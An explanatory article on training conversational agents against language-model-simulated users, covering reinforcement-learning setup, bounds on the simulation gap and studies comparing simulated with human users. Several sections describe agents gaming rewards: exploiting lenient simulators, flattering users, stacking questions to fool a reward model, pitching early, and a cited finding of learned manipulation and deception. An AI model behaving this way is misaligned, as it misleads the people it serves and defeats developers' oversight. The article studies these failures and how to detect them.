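# Exploitability of language-model-simulated users in training conversational agents

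## How conversational agents are trained on simulated users

A user simulator is a model that writes the user's turns in a conversation in place of a person. Developers of chatbots, tutoring programs and customer-service agents use simulators to test an agent before people use it and, increasingly, to train it. In training, the agent holds many thousands of conversations with the simulator, and an algorithm makes the agent more likely to give replies that led to high scores. Today the simulator is usually a large language model, much like the agent. The agent learns whatever raises its score, and a reply may do that because it is helpful, because the simulator is a poor copy of a person, or because the reply exploits a weakness that the simulator shares with people.

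User simulation dates to the 1970s in information retrieval and to a few decades later in dialogue research, according to Bernard and Balog (2024) in *Towards a Formal Characterization of User Simulation Objectives in Conversational Information Access*. Dialogue researchers had statistical models of user behavior by 1997 and agenda-based simulators, with handwritten rules, by 2007 (*Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI*, 2025). An agenda-based simulator turns a goal, such as booking a cheap flight, into a list of things to say and revises the list during the conversation. *Limitations of Current Evaluation Practices for Conversational Recommender Systems* (2025) describes this design as transparent, but the developer has to know the domain well to build it. Neural-network simulators instead learned user behavior from recorded dialogues, and needed many of them.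 Researchers were training agents on simulators by 2002, and by 2005 they were testing such agents with user models other than the one used in training. With language models, a prompt can now do what once required a large body of user data and a simulator tailored to one task, according to Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *A Survey on LLM-based Conversational User Simulation*.

### Reinforcement learning for dialogue

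In reinforcement learning, an agent tries replies and learns from the scores they receive, without needing to be shown correct answers. Each message in a conversation is a turn, and the conversation history is everything both sides have written so far. The agent's policy is the rule that picks a reply given that history. A language model assigns a probability to every possible reply, and the program draws one according to those probabilities. The reward is a number that grades a reply or a whole conversation. An update is a small change to the model's parameters that makes high-reward replies more probable and low-reward replies less probable.

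Bernard and Balog write the aim of this training as a formula in which the user appears explicitly. In a simpler notation it comes to this:

$$\text{choose } \pi \text{ to maximize}\quad J(\pi,\mu)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi,\mu}\big[r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\cdots\big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's policy and $\mu$ is the user's behavior. The reward at turn $t$, $r_t$, can depend on the history, the agent's reply and the user's reaction to it. The factor $\gamma$, which is at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the conversations the agent and user might have. The best policy has the highest expected total.

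That total depends on $\mu$ as much as on $\pi$. Put a simulator in the user's place and the formula still has a best policy, but it is the best policy for the simulator. (How far an agent's results with the two can differ is a question for which Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, derive a formal bound.)

### Once through the loop

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained assistants on everyday requests, such as shortening a blog post. The steps below follow their procedure.

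A simulated conversation begins with a goal that the agent never receives, such as cutting a 900-word post to 300 words while keeping the opening anecdote. Suh and colleagues took their goals from WildChat, a public collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT models, by having a language model summarize what each person wanted. The simulator gets the goal in its prompt and writes the first turn, perhaps the pasted post and "make this shorter". The agent returns 600 words. The simulator, whose input now includes the goal and the exchange so far, replies that the post is still too long. The agent cuts again and loses the anecdote, and the simulator may or may not object. The conversation ends when the simulator produces an end-of-conversation marker or after five rounds, a limit that 91% of WildChat conversations fit within.

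Two other language models, the judges, then receive the transcript and the hidden goal, and each grades the agent's helpfulness from 0 to 10. The average of the two grades is the reward for the conversation. Suh and colleagues update the agent with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which runs several conversations from the same starting point and compares their rewards. If five attempts at the blog post score 8, 6, 6, 5 and 5, the mean is 6, so GRPO raises the probability of the agent's replies in the attempt that scored 8 and lowers it for the replies in the attempts that scored 5. The attempts that scored 6 have almost no effect. Every reply in a conversation gets the same reward, so a useless remark in a high-scoring attempt becomes more probable along with the edit that earned the score.

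The simulator stays fixed throughout training. *MIMESIS* (2026), which uses the same algorithm, explains that the agent responds to a history that includes the simulator's messages, but the update excludes them so that the agent does not learn to write them. Suh and colleagues ran 320 conversations per step for about 300 steps, or roughly 100,000 conversations, in about three days on eight graphics processors.

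### The two jobs of a simulated user

In the blog-post case the simulator wrote messages and separate judges did the scoring. A simulated user can do either job, or both.

A simulator that writes the user's next turn supplies what reinforcement-learning researchers call the dynamics, meaning how the situation changes after the agent acts. Suh and colleagues call the user the environment's transition function, because the user's reaction determines the history that the agent has to deal with next. A simulator that only writes turns does not grade the agent, but it still affects the grade. For example, if its second message reveals the whole hidden goal, the agent can finish the task without ever learning to ask for it.

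The agent's grade can come from many kinds of checks. Lin and Tomlin (2025), in *User Simulators Bridge RL with Real-World Interaction*, note that for a coding task it can be whether the final program is correct. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) describes τ-bench, a customer-service test in which a language model plays an airline or shop customer and a program passes or fails the agent by checking the final state of a database.

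The scorer can also be another model, with its own weaknesses. In one experiment in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), DeepSeek 4.1 Flash wrote a patient's messages while a separate reward model scored each of up to four replies from the agent. The agent learned to game the reward model, for instance by putting several questions in one reply, and it had learned the same habit in training without a simulated patient. A gamed reward is therefore not always evidence of a flaw in the simulated user.

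When the simulated user supplies the score, it rates the agent itself. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) built a simulator that writes a rating from 1 to 5 before each of its messages. They used it to train a small assistant twice, once on these ratings and once on an external judge's grades, and measured the share of checklist items the assistant satisfied on 1,024 real user tasks. The share was 28.8% before training, 41.1% after training with the judge and 41.4% after training on the simulator's own ratings. The last two results are too close to tell apart, but the run without a judge took less than half the computation, which is a practical reason to have one model both simulate the user and score the agent.

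The simulator's ratings match people's only loosely, however. Naous and colleagues checked them on *SimulatorArena* (2025), a benchmark of 909 conversations that people held with assistants and then rated. The simulator's ratings correlated with the human ones at 0.38, against 0.24 for a prompted model of the same size. When one model both plays the user and rates the conversation, a single defect can steer the conversation and inflate the rating.

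### Kinds of simulator

The most common kind is the role-playing simulator, a model trained to follow instructions and then prompted to act as a user. Suh and colleagues took their prompt from an earlier project, CollabLLM. The prompt tells the model to stay in character, make "vague or incomplete demands" at first, and occasionally make mistakes. This approach is popular largely because it requires no human data.

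A persona prompt adds a description of a particular type of user. Suh and colleagues drew personas at random from a small pool that included an impatient user who writes "just answer" and a careless typist who misspells about one word in five. All the attempts in a GRPO group got the same persona, since otherwise the agent would be penalized merely for drawing a difficult user. In *PersonaForge* (2026), personas control not only the user's style but also what users withhold, how gradually they reveal it and how they correct the agent. Ni and colleagues classify simulators by whom they imitate, from an average user to a demographic type to one real person with a message history. They use the term "role play" only for imitations of a specific character, such as "Mark Zuckerberg at 20", which is narrower than the usual sense.

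Developers build a fine-tuned simulator by training a model to predict the user's side of real conversations. Suh and colleagues did this with 268,636 WildChat conversations, and their model also learned to predict when the person left. Such simulators write more like people, but Naous and colleagues point out that they are hard to direct towards a chosen task, so developers often train them on conversations paired with a short statement of the user's goal. *MUSE* (2026) further trains the simulator with reinforcement learning, using a reward model that scores each simulated message against a target profile.

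Some fine-tuned simulators also write a private note, called a hidden state, before each message. In Naous and colleagues' design, the note contains a thought, the rating, a verdict on whether the agent followed the instruction, a label for the reaction and a few words of feedback. In one example, the agent has produced faulty code. The note gives a rating of 1 and the feedback "Invalid JSON format", but the visible message only pastes in the error. Much real dissatisfaction may be silent in this way, since about 85% of the follow-up messages in their WildChat data contain neither criticism nor praise. However, WildChat doesn't record what its users were thinking. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote all 238,636 training notes from the transcripts, so the hidden state is one model's guess at a person's reasons. *MIMESIS* instead uses simulated thoughts as coaching notes on the agent's individual replies,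 and takes its reward from the task.

### Why developers use them

Training agents on simulated users avoids the cost of paying people. Suh and colleagues paid study participants $10 for a session of about 40 minutes. At that rate, a single training run of 100,000 sessions would cost $1 million and take about 67,000 hours of participants' time. Studies with people are also hard to repeat exactly, as *SimulatorArena* notes, whereas a developer can run the same simulator on every new version of an agent. Simulators are safer too, because a half-trained agent may give bad or harmful advice, and no person receives it.

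The remaining reason to use simulated users is that they let the agent practise over several turns. An agent trained on recorded conversations only ever adds a reply to a history that someone else produced. Wang and colleagues give the example of a mathematics tutor that makes a small mistake in its first turn. A real student would point out the mistake or get confused, and the tutor would have to recover. The recorded transcript continues as if the mistake had never happened, so the tutor gets no practice in recovering. Lin and Tomlin add that expert demonstrations of long tasks are becoming prohibitively expensive to collect, and that good tutors and salespeople learn through experience anyway.

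By 2026, researchers routinely trained conversational agents on simulated users. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) lists two training environments from 2025 in which a language model plays the user: SWEET-RL, for agents that collaborate with a person, and UserRL, for agents that use software tools. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) treats tool use with simulated users as a separate category. Suh and colleagues cite about ten earlier projects that use the simplest role-playing design.

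Simulated users have also helped to train a large released model. *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes simulated users with distinct personas who talked to thousands of different agents. A judge model kept only the successful conversations, and Kimi K2 learned by imitating them. This supervised training put less pressure on the simulator than reinforcement learning would have, but some pressure remained because the filter favored any behavior that passed it.

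### Two ways for the training to go wrong

Simulator exploitation means gaining reward through a feature of the simulator that people lack. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that proposes a badly flawed edit to a document. A person would reject the edit and ask for another, but an uncalibrated simulator may accept it and add a compliment. In the blog-post case, the simulator thanks the agent that lost the anecdote, and the conversation ends. If the simulator also supplies the score, the careless cut earns a high reward. *LOGIGEN* (2026) calls this kind of exploitation "user-simulator hacking". Lin and Tomlin expect reinforcement learning at sufficient scale to find any such weakness that exists, even a strange phrase that forces the simulator to cooperate but would have no effect on a person.

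A shared vulnerability is a weakness that the simulator and at least some people both have. Suppose the agent prefaces every draft by telling the user how gifted a writer they are. Both the simulator and a person who enjoys flattery will rate the agent higher. The agent has learned something true about people, so the habit will carry over to them. Suh and colleagues acknowledge this danger, citing experiments from 2024 in which language models trained on simulated users' feedback learned targeted manipulation and deception.

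A trial with real users would probably expose the careless cuts, because people would complain. It could easily miss the flattery, since real users would also rate it highly. A more faithful simulator might not help with the flattery either, because it would reproduce people's liking for praise.

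## How an error in the simulated user becomes something the agent learns

An agent learns to cut carelessly, or to flatter, from the user's next message and the reward that follows. How far a simulator can mislead the agent therefore depends on how the simulator's next message differs from the one a person would have written. Reinforcement-learning theory can be used to measure that difference and put an upper limit on the damage it can do to a fixed agent, but most of the trouble arises because an agent changes during training.

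### Measuring the simulator's error

A transition function gives the probability of each message $u$ the user might write next, given the history $h$ and the agent's reply $a$. It is written $\mathcal{T}_{\text{real}}(u\mid h,a)$ for people and $\mathcal{T}_{\text{sim}}(u\mid h,a)$ for the simulator. Suppose that when the agent returns the blog post without its anecdote, 60% of people would object and 40% would say thanks, whereas the simulator objects 20% of the time and says thanks 80% of the time. The probabilities differ by 0.4 for objections and 0.4 for thanks, so the $\ell_1$ distance, which is the sum of these differences, is 0.8. The distance is 0 if the simulator and people write each message with the same probability, and 2 if they never write the same message.

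Wang and colleagues define the simulator's error at turn $t$ as the average of this distance over the conversations that the agent would have with people:

$$\delta_t=\mathbb{E}_{(h,a)\,\sim\,\text{real conversations at turn }t}\Big[\sum_u\big|\mathcal{T}_{\text{real}}(u\mid h,a)-\mathcal{T}_{\text{sim}}(u\mid h,a)\big|\Big]$$

The turns run from 0 to $H-1$, where the horizon $H$ is the number of turns in a conversation. The reward at each turn has absolute value at most $R_{\max}$, and later rewards are not discounted. The expected return of a policy $\pi$ is its average total reward per conversation, written $J_{\text{real}}(\pi)$ with people and $J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)$ with the simulator.

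### A ceiling on the gap

Wang and colleagues prove that

$$\big|J_{\text{real}}(\pi)-J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)\big|\;\le\;R_{\max}\sum_{i=0}^{H-1}(H-i)\,\delta_i$$

The proof tracks how the real and simulated conversations drift apart. Let $\Delta_t$ be the $\ell_1$ distance between the histories that the agent meets at turn $t$ with people and those it meets with the simulator. Both kinds of conversation begin from the same opening messages, so $\Delta_0=0$. Now imagine a hybrid in which people write everything up to turn $t$ and the simulator writes the next message. The hybrid differs from the real conversations only in that one message, by $\delta_t$ on average. It differs from the simulated conversations by at most $\Delta_t$, because the same agent and the same simulator act in both from turn $t$ on, and applying one rule to two sets of histories cannot push them further apart. Going from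 real to simulated by way of the hybrid gives

$$\Delta_{t+1}\le\Delta_t+\delta_t,\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad \Delta_t\le\delta_0+\delta_1+\dots+\delta_{t-1}$$

The reward at turn $t$ depends on the history, the agent's reply and the user's reaction. The probabilities of these combinations differ by at most $\Delta_t+\delta_t$ between people and the simulator, so the expected reward at that turn differs by at most $R_{\max}(\Delta_t+\delta_t)$. Adding these differences over all turns gives the bound, where $\delta_i$ is counted $H-i$ times because it enters at turn $i$ and at every later turn.

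With an error of 0.1 at every turn and $R_{\max}=1$, the ceiling is $0.1\times(5+4+3+2+1)=1.5$ for a five-turn conversation, out of a possible return of 5. For ten turns it is 5.5 out of a possible 10. Doubling the length of the conversation nearly quadruples the ceiling because each early error has more turns left to affect.

The true gap may be far smaller, because the errors can cancel if the simulator is too lenient about as often as it is too harsh. Wang and colleagues also allow for negative rewards. If rewards run only from 0 to 1, the same steps give bounds half as large (0.75 and 2.75). Such bounds are called simulation lemmas. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) credits the classic one to Kearns and Singh in 2002 and states a version that averages the error over simulated rather than real experience. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*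 (2024) gives a tighter bound than the classic lemma.

For conversations, the ceiling should also not be read as an estimate because the distance $\delta$ counts every difference in wording. If people write "shorter pls" where the simulator writes "Please make it shorter", $\delta$ may be close to 2 even though the agent would do the same thing in either case. At ten turns, any $\delta$ above about 0.18 allows a gap as large as the whole possible return. Wang and colleagues' experiments do not show how large $\delta$ is for people, because the conversations used to calibrate their simulator came from a larger language model. The formula does establish that errors accumulate over turns and that early ones can do the most harm.

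### Why training widens the gap

The bound holds for one fixed policy, and $\delta$ is an average over that policy's conversations. Training changes the policy to favor whatever behavior scores well with the simulator.

Suppose the agent has two strategies. The honest one scores an average of 0.7 per conversation with both the simulator and people. The exploiting one scores 0.9 with the simulator, which rewards something about it that people do not, and 0.5 with people. Before training, the agent uses the exploiting strategy in one conversation out of ten, so it averages 0.72 with the simulator and 0.68 with people. A developer who checked the simulator then would find a gap of 0.04 and be satisfied. During training, the exploiting conversations score above their group's average and the honest ones below it, so each update makes exploitation more probable. By the end, the agent always uses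 the exploiting strategy and scores 0.9 with the simulator and 0.5 with people. The gap has grown tenfold, to 0.4, although the simulator has not changed.

None of this violates the bound, because $\delta$ is defined by an average over the agent's conversations and changes as they do. It depends on both the simulator and the agent, so a value measured with the untrained agent does not apply to the trained one.

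If the gap were at most $\varepsilon$ for every policy the agent could learn, the policy with the best simulated score would be at most $2\varepsilon$ worse with people than the best one available, because its own score could be up to $\varepsilon$ too high and the better policy's score up to $\varepsilon$ too low. Low average error on recorded conversations does not guarantee such a bound. *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2012) analyzes what happens when a controller, such as one for a simulated helicopter, learns in a model fitted to data from an earlier controller. Its guarantee multiplies the model's average error by a mismatch factor, which is the largest ratio between how often the new policy reaches a situation and how often that situation occurred in the data. The factor has no upper limit, since the new policy may reach situations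 that never occurred in the data. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a version of the simulation lemma with a separate term for the distance between the new policy and the one that produced the data.

Suppose a simulator copies people perfectly except at 1% of the moments in its training data, where the distance is 1. These might be the moments when the agent says it has already checked the draft against every requirement. The average error is 0.01, and the ceiling for five turns is 0.15. If the trained agent says this in half of its turns, the average error rises to 0.5 and the ceiling to 7.5, which is more than the maximum possible return of 5.

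Ross and Bagnell expect something close to this worst case in practice. Where data are scarce, a model may greatly underestimate how bad a situation is, and training then steers the policy toward it. Overestimates steer the agent away from situations it should not avoid. If the simulated user gets annoyed at clarifying questions that people would welcome, for example, the agent stops asking them, and the error goes unnoticed because the agent no longer asks the questions that would reveal it.

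Fine-tuned simulators have the same weakness, even though they learn from real users. Suh and colleagues warn that as an assistant changes, it may steer conversations into regions where their fine-tuned simulator had no training data. The simulator could then write unrealistic messages that the assistant learns to exploit.

A robotics experiment shows that an optimizer can find errors that an ordinary test set misses. In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) had a simulated robot arm choose among 256 candidate plans using a scorer trained on pairwise preferences. They ran the plans on the exact physics, so any failure came from the scorer. In a drawer-opening task, a scorer trained on 500 computer-labeled pairs ranked 88% of unseen pairs correctly, but its scores for the planner's own candidates had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true returns. When the planner followed the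 scores more aggressively, the true return fell from 707 to 504 and the drawer stayed shut in 9 of 20 runs. With a perfect scorer, the return was 1,090. A scorer trained on 300 pairs labeled by a person ranked 97% of unseen pairs correctly, yet the drawer never opened in 20 runs of aggressive search. The experiment tested a flawed scorer rather than a simulated user, so its figures don't measure how large the loss would be in conversation.

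### Luck and systematic error

A gap can open even if the simulator has no bias at all. Imagine 100 strategies that would each earn exactly 0.7 with people. The developer measures each in simulation, with random errors that average zero and typically come to about 0.05. The best-looking of the 100 will score about 0.83 on average, and the best of 1,000 about 0.86. With people the winner earns 0.7, like all the others. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls this the optimizer's curse and writes it as an inequality:

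$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_k X_k\big]\;\ge\;\max_k\,\mathbb{E}[X_k]$$

Here $X_k$ is the measured score of strategy $k$. Taking the maximum favors strategies whose errors raised their scores. In *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Muratore, Gienger and Peters apply the same reasoning to robots that train on a random sample of simulators. On average, the controller that scores best on the sample looks better than it is, even if the simulators' errors average out to zero. They also show that the best controller's expected score on the sample never rises as the sample grows.

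Running more conversations therefore reduces errors due to chance, and few remain after 100,000, but it does not correct a simulator that is wrong in the same way every time. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) gives an example with a single adjustable treatment. The benefit rises steadily with the dose, reaches 1 at 99% of the maximum dose and then drops to 0 at the maximum. A straight line fitted to unlimited data fits very well, with a mean squared error of about 0.003. Anyone using the line to choose a dose would pick the maximum, where the predicted benefit is 0.995 and the actual benefit is 0. A second line fitted to fresh data would be identical, so it would support the same choice.

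The same thing happened in a more realistic case. Bastani and colleagues simulated the assignment of refugees to cities so that no assignment could beat a random one. Using the standard evaluation method, they still estimated employment gains of about 60%. A developer who checks an agent with a second simulator built the same way as the first is in a similar position to someone fitting the second line.

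The two-strategy example above is a systematic error, which does more harm than luck because the agent ends up with a worse strategy than the one it replaced. When luck picks a winner among equally good strategies, the winner is only overrated. One name for the problem is "planner overfitting", which *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Abel and colleagues, 2018) uses for behavior optimized to exploit a model's errors. To tell luck from systematic error, a developer can run the finished agent with the same simulator on new goals. The score will drop if it came from luck and will be high again if it came from a systematic error. Bakshi and Bose found a similar split in their robots. In some tasks the scorer's rating of what the robot actually did rose as the true return fell, and in others both fell. They interpret the first pattern as the planner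 finding situations the scorer overrates, and the second as the planner choosing plans that only looked good in advance, but they don't claim to have proven this.

### Three outcomes and how to tell them apart

An agent can do well in simulation and badly with people without having exploited the simulator. Suh and colleagues point out that role-playing simulators write predictable messages, so the transition function is nearly deterministic, whereas people rephrase confusingly, skip steps and get frustrated. The agent may deserve every reward for its replies to the few kinds of user it meets in training and still be unprepared for the rest.

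With simulator exploitation and shared vulnerability, by contrast, the agent earns rewards that it did not deserve. The three outcomes predict different observations about a habit that training has strengthened:

| Outcome | People's reaction to the habit itself | What an independent check finds |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow practice | They approve, as the simulator did | The replies are good in familiar situations and poor in unfamiliar ones |
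| Simulator exploitation | They object or are unmoved | The user gains nothing or is worse off |
| Shared vulnerability | At least some approve, as the simulator did | The user is worse off despite the approval |

To collect the first observation, a developer could stop simulated conversations from late in training just after the agent's reply and have people with the same goal write the next message. If they complain about the missing anecdote, though the simulator thanked the agent, the agent has exploited the simulator. If they are satisfied, and the post really is good, the developer can then have people hold whole conversations from the start. An agent that practiced on a narrow range of conversations should do well in these until someone changes their mind or leaves out something essential.

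A cheaper check is cross-simulator evaluation, which Suh and colleagues propose for separating real improvement from skill at handling one simulator's quirks. If the agent's advantage disappears with a different simulator, something specific to the first one probably produced it. But narrow practice and exploitation can both cause such a drop, and Suh and colleagues offer both explanations for the drops in their own tests. If the advantage remains, that is reassuring only if the second simulator doesn't share the first one's errors, which is doubtful if both are prompted versions of similar models. Flattery that works on people may well work on every simulator too, so this test could miss it.

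Retraining the agent with a changed simulator should help further separate the causes. A wider range of simulated users should fix problems caused by narrow practice without removing good habits. Correcting the simulator's flaw should remove a habit that depended on it, but a shared vulnerability may survive both changes.

Ratings from people can miss a shared vulnerability, as in the flattery case, and Bakshi and Bose encountered a similar problem. They had a person compare 100 pairs of plans and used the results to adjust how much the robot relied on its scorer. When the comparisons came from the person whose labels had trained the scorer, the robot relied on it too much and opened the drawer in 5 of 10 runs. When they came from the other author, the robot acted cautiously and succeeded in all 10. A statistical correction for the many pairs the first person called ties also brought success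 in all 10, so a shared bias may not be the whole explanation. For the flattered blogger, the check has to come from outside the conversation, such as from an editor who sees the draft without the compliments or from the number of readers who finish the post. An average over all users can also hide a habit that harms only a few of them.

### Why an objective reward is not enough

Developers can remove one route by which the simulator's errors reach the agent if they have a program check the result instead of letting the simulator score it. A program that inspects a database isn't swayed by how pleasing the agent's messages are. But the simulator can still affect the score, because it writes the messages that determine whether the agent reaches the right result.

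Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a model to ask customers clarifying questions in τ-bench. Their reward involves no opinion from the user. It compares how probable the model finds the customer's true goal $G$ before and after a question $Q$ and its answer $A$:

$$R=\frac{1}{L}\Big[\log P(G\mid x,Q,A)-\log P(G\mid x)\Big]$$

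Here $x$ is the conversation so far and $L$ is the length of the goal in tokens, the word fragments that language models process. If the typical probability per token rises from 0.2 to 0.6, the reward is $\log 3$, or about 1.1. The formula is a sensible measure of how much the model has learned about the goal. However, if a simulator is so helpful that it reveals the goal when asked a generic question, "Could you tell me more?" gets the same reward as a well-aimed question. Deng and colleagues report that the model then tends to game the reward without learning to ask useful questions. A real customer might answer "like what?", and the agent would have nothing to follow up with. Deng and colleagues therefore trained with a stricter simulator that reveals details only when the question is specific and relevant.

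Wang and colleagues also reward only the final result, by comparing an edited document with a reference text or checking the answer to a mathematics problem. Their simulator has the reference solution in its prompt, and they note that uncalibrated simulators tend to reveal such information too early or accept incorrect work. An agent that repeats a leaked answer passes even if the check is perfectly accurate. If the simulator accepts a bad draft, the agent gets a low score but misses the complaint that would have let it practise repairing the draft. *LOGIGEN* also uses tasks that a program can verify, and it suspects that its agent found phrasings that reliably drew favorable replies from one simulator.

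When the only reward comes at the end of the conversation, the same proof shows that the gap is at most $R_{\max}(\delta_0+\delta_1+\dots+\delta_{H-1})$. This limit grows only in proportion to the number of turns, but the possible return is now just $R_{\max}$. An error of 0.1 per turn therefore allows a gap of half the possible return at five turns and all of it at ten, compared with 30% and 55% when every turn had its own reward. The percentages are higher because the whole reward now depends on the end of the conversation, when it has had the most time to drift.

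How well an objective check guards against shared vulnerabilities depends on what it measures. Complimenting the customer does not help an agent pass a check on whether a refund reached the right account. A check on whether the customer accepted an upgrade is just as objective, but it rewards any pressure that makes customers accept.

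## Where language-model users behave unlike people

Researchers have compared simulated users with people in customer service, shopping, search, coding and writing. The agents in these comparisons had already finished training, so the results show what an agent could learn to exploit, not what one has learned to exploit.

### People in the simulator's place

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* replaced τ-bench's simulated customers with 451 US residents. Each participant read a customer's instructions, chatted with the agent as that customer and then filled in a survey about it. Three separate groups each covered the same 165 tasks, which allowed comparisons between people. Then 31 language models played the same customers. The agent (GPT-5.2) and the program that checks the database were the same throughout.

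The study compares conduct on four dimensions: communication style, the amount and timing of the information a customer gives, clarification (questions, doubt and certainty), and reactions to errors. Each dimension combines several rates, most of which software counts using word lists and text patterns. If a rate is $M$ for the simulator and $H$ for people, the simulator scores

$$100\times\frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}$$

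The score is 100 when the rates are equal. GPT-4o wrote turns of three words or fewer 1.0% of the time and people did so 29.0% of the time, so it scores about 7 on that rate. Other rates differed less:

| Share of the customer's turns that | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| have three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| contain a polite expression | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
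| switch to another approach or request | 8.4% | 19.1% |

The User-Sim Index is the average of six scores out of 100. Four cover the dimensions of conduct. The fifth measures how closely the agent's success rate with the simulator matches its rate with people on tasks of similar difficulty, and the sixth measures how closely the simulator's survey answers match people's. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while people scored 92.9 when compared with other people.

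The index is a rough guide to what matters in training, because a difference in politeness can count as much as a difference in how much the customer reveals. The reaction scores also include irritation even when the agent had not just made a mistake. The participants were acting out someone else's problem, so they may have been more patient than real customers.

The agent's success rate is more direct evidence that simulated customers are easier to serve. It was 63.6% with people and higher with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the highest. The rate was lower with the four models built specifically to imitate people than with people themselves, but the study attributes this to the models' trouble following complex instructions rather than to greater realism.

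### Volunteered detail

In one τ-bench task, a customer wants to return an air purifier. The human participant playing the customer answered the agent's questions in fragments, couldn't identify the order and needed eight turns. GPT-4o, in the same role, gave the details in full sentences and finished in three. Simulated search users in *AutoSim* (2026) also wrote more than real users, with 37.5 words per message against 12.8.

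An agent trained with simulated users who explain everything at the start does not need to ask questions, so it could be poorly prepared for someone who writes only "I need help with a return". This would be narrow practice rather than exploitation, since acting at once is the right response to those simulated users.

Fine-tuned simulators can have the opposite fault and leave out part of their goal. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026), UserLM-8B, a simulator trained on WildChat, had conveyed only 68% of its goal by the end of the conversation. Turns that the paper classes as empty, a sign that a simulator has gone off script, made up 6.9% of real users' turns and 18.6% to 50.5% of most fine-tuned simulators' turns. Real users instead spent a third of their turns only repeating what they had already said. If a simulator never mentions part of its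 goal and the agent loses reward for missing it, the agent could learn to guess at common requirements instead of finding out what the user wants.

### Patience

For *ConvApparel* (Meshi, Balog and colleagues, 2026), Google researchers collected 4,146 conversations in which 897 paid participants looked for clothes with the help of an assistant. To test the participants' patience, they gave about a fifth of the shopping tasks to a deliberately bad agent that misread keywords, dwelt on trivial details and searched a degraded index. Participants reported more than twice as much frustration with it as with the good agent.

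Meshi and colleagues then built three simulators from Gemini models. The first had only a prompt, which told it to quit if it felt "overly annoyed". The second was also given three similar human conversations before each message, and the third was fine-tuned on human conversations. The prompted simulator adapted poorly to the bad agent, and Meshi and Goldman (2026), in a shorter account also titled *ConvApparel*, describe it as "unnaturally polite and patient". The other two showed more frustration and accepted fewer recommendations, much as people did, even when their examples came only from conversations with the good agent. This is encouraging for training, where the agent keeps changing, but the experiment covered only one kind of bad agent.

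None of the three simulators passed for human. A classifier trained to tell real conversations from simulated ones gave the simulated ones an average probability of 0.004 of being human. A much simpler program that used only single words and word pairs was right 92% of the time, so wording alone is usually enough to identify simulated conversations. An agent may gain nothing from exploiting many of these differences in wording.

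Real customers can also lose interest, which participants with an assigned task have little reason to do. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, used 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of whom paid. Chen cut off a sample of these conversations at several points, had a simulator write the customer's next message, and had another language model classify the real and simulated messages. In one case, the customer had written "Busy", but the simulator wrote "How much?"

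Simulated customers differed most clearly from real ones after a sales pitch. Real customers appeared to be considering the purchase in 45% of their next messages, compared with 75% for simulated customers. After the agent pushed for a decision, real customers resisted in 18.9% of their messages and simulated customers in 10.7%. An agent rewarded for signs of interest could therefore learn to pitch early and often. Chen warns of this but did not train an agent, and the test covered single messages rather than whole simulated conversations.

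Telling the simulator that it could be uninterested or impatient nearly removed the average error. On a five-step scale from resisting to deciding, simulated customers went from 0.24 steps too keen to 0.04 steps too reluctant. However, they were still too keen in conversations where the real customer never paid, and had become too reluctant in those where the customer did. Chen concludes that the simulator cannot tell who should walk away, but the evidence doesn't establish this. The simulator is given only the conversation so far, whereas the customer's next message also depends on things the conversation hasn't revealed, such as a tight budget. Even a perfect simulator would therefore look too keen compared with customers who later left and too reluctant compared with those who later paid. The result for sales pitches is firmer because it doesn't sort customers by what they did afterwards.

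If a simulated user never leaves, the agent loses little by stalling. It could ask needless questions or offer one weak draft after another until the user accepts one. Capping the number of turns or discounting later rewards limits this, but neither reproduces the risk that the user gives up after the second bad answer.

### Agreement

When an agent in τ-bench pulled up the wrong booking, the human playing the customer twice wrote "Wrong reservation". When GPT-4o played the customer in the same task, the agent said that a booking was not for the trip GPT-4o had described. GPT-4o apologized but still asked the agent to add three bags to that booking. An agent trained with such a customer could learn that it doesn't need to check before acting.

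Some newer models push back more often than people do. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) had simulators write the user's next message in about 1,800 WildChat conversations where the assistant had clearly challenged or endorsed a position the user had stated. People who replied pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements, while the main simulator, GPT-6 Luna, pushed back after 27.1% of each. Three of the four other simulators also pushed back more often than people did, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so less often. Claude Opus 5.5, tested on about 200 of the conversations, pushed back after 43.4% of challenges and 23.6% of endorsements.

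Luna's reactions depended most on whether the assistant was right. When the assistant endorsed a claim that a judge model labeled false, Luna objected 58.1% of the time, compared with 12.2% for real users. Luna often disputed a claim made by the user it was simulating. In one conversation, the user had argued that, as seen from outside, nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant agreed. The real user repeated the argument, while Luna explained what was wrong with it.

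These results depend on labels from language models. GPT-6.1 Sol, which judged correctness, is from the same family as Luna, although Luna's pattern also held when Claude Opus 5.5 relabeled 150 of the challenges. Huang's users were defending an opinion rather than following a customer's instructions, so the contrast with τ-bench may be due as much to the situation as to the newer models.

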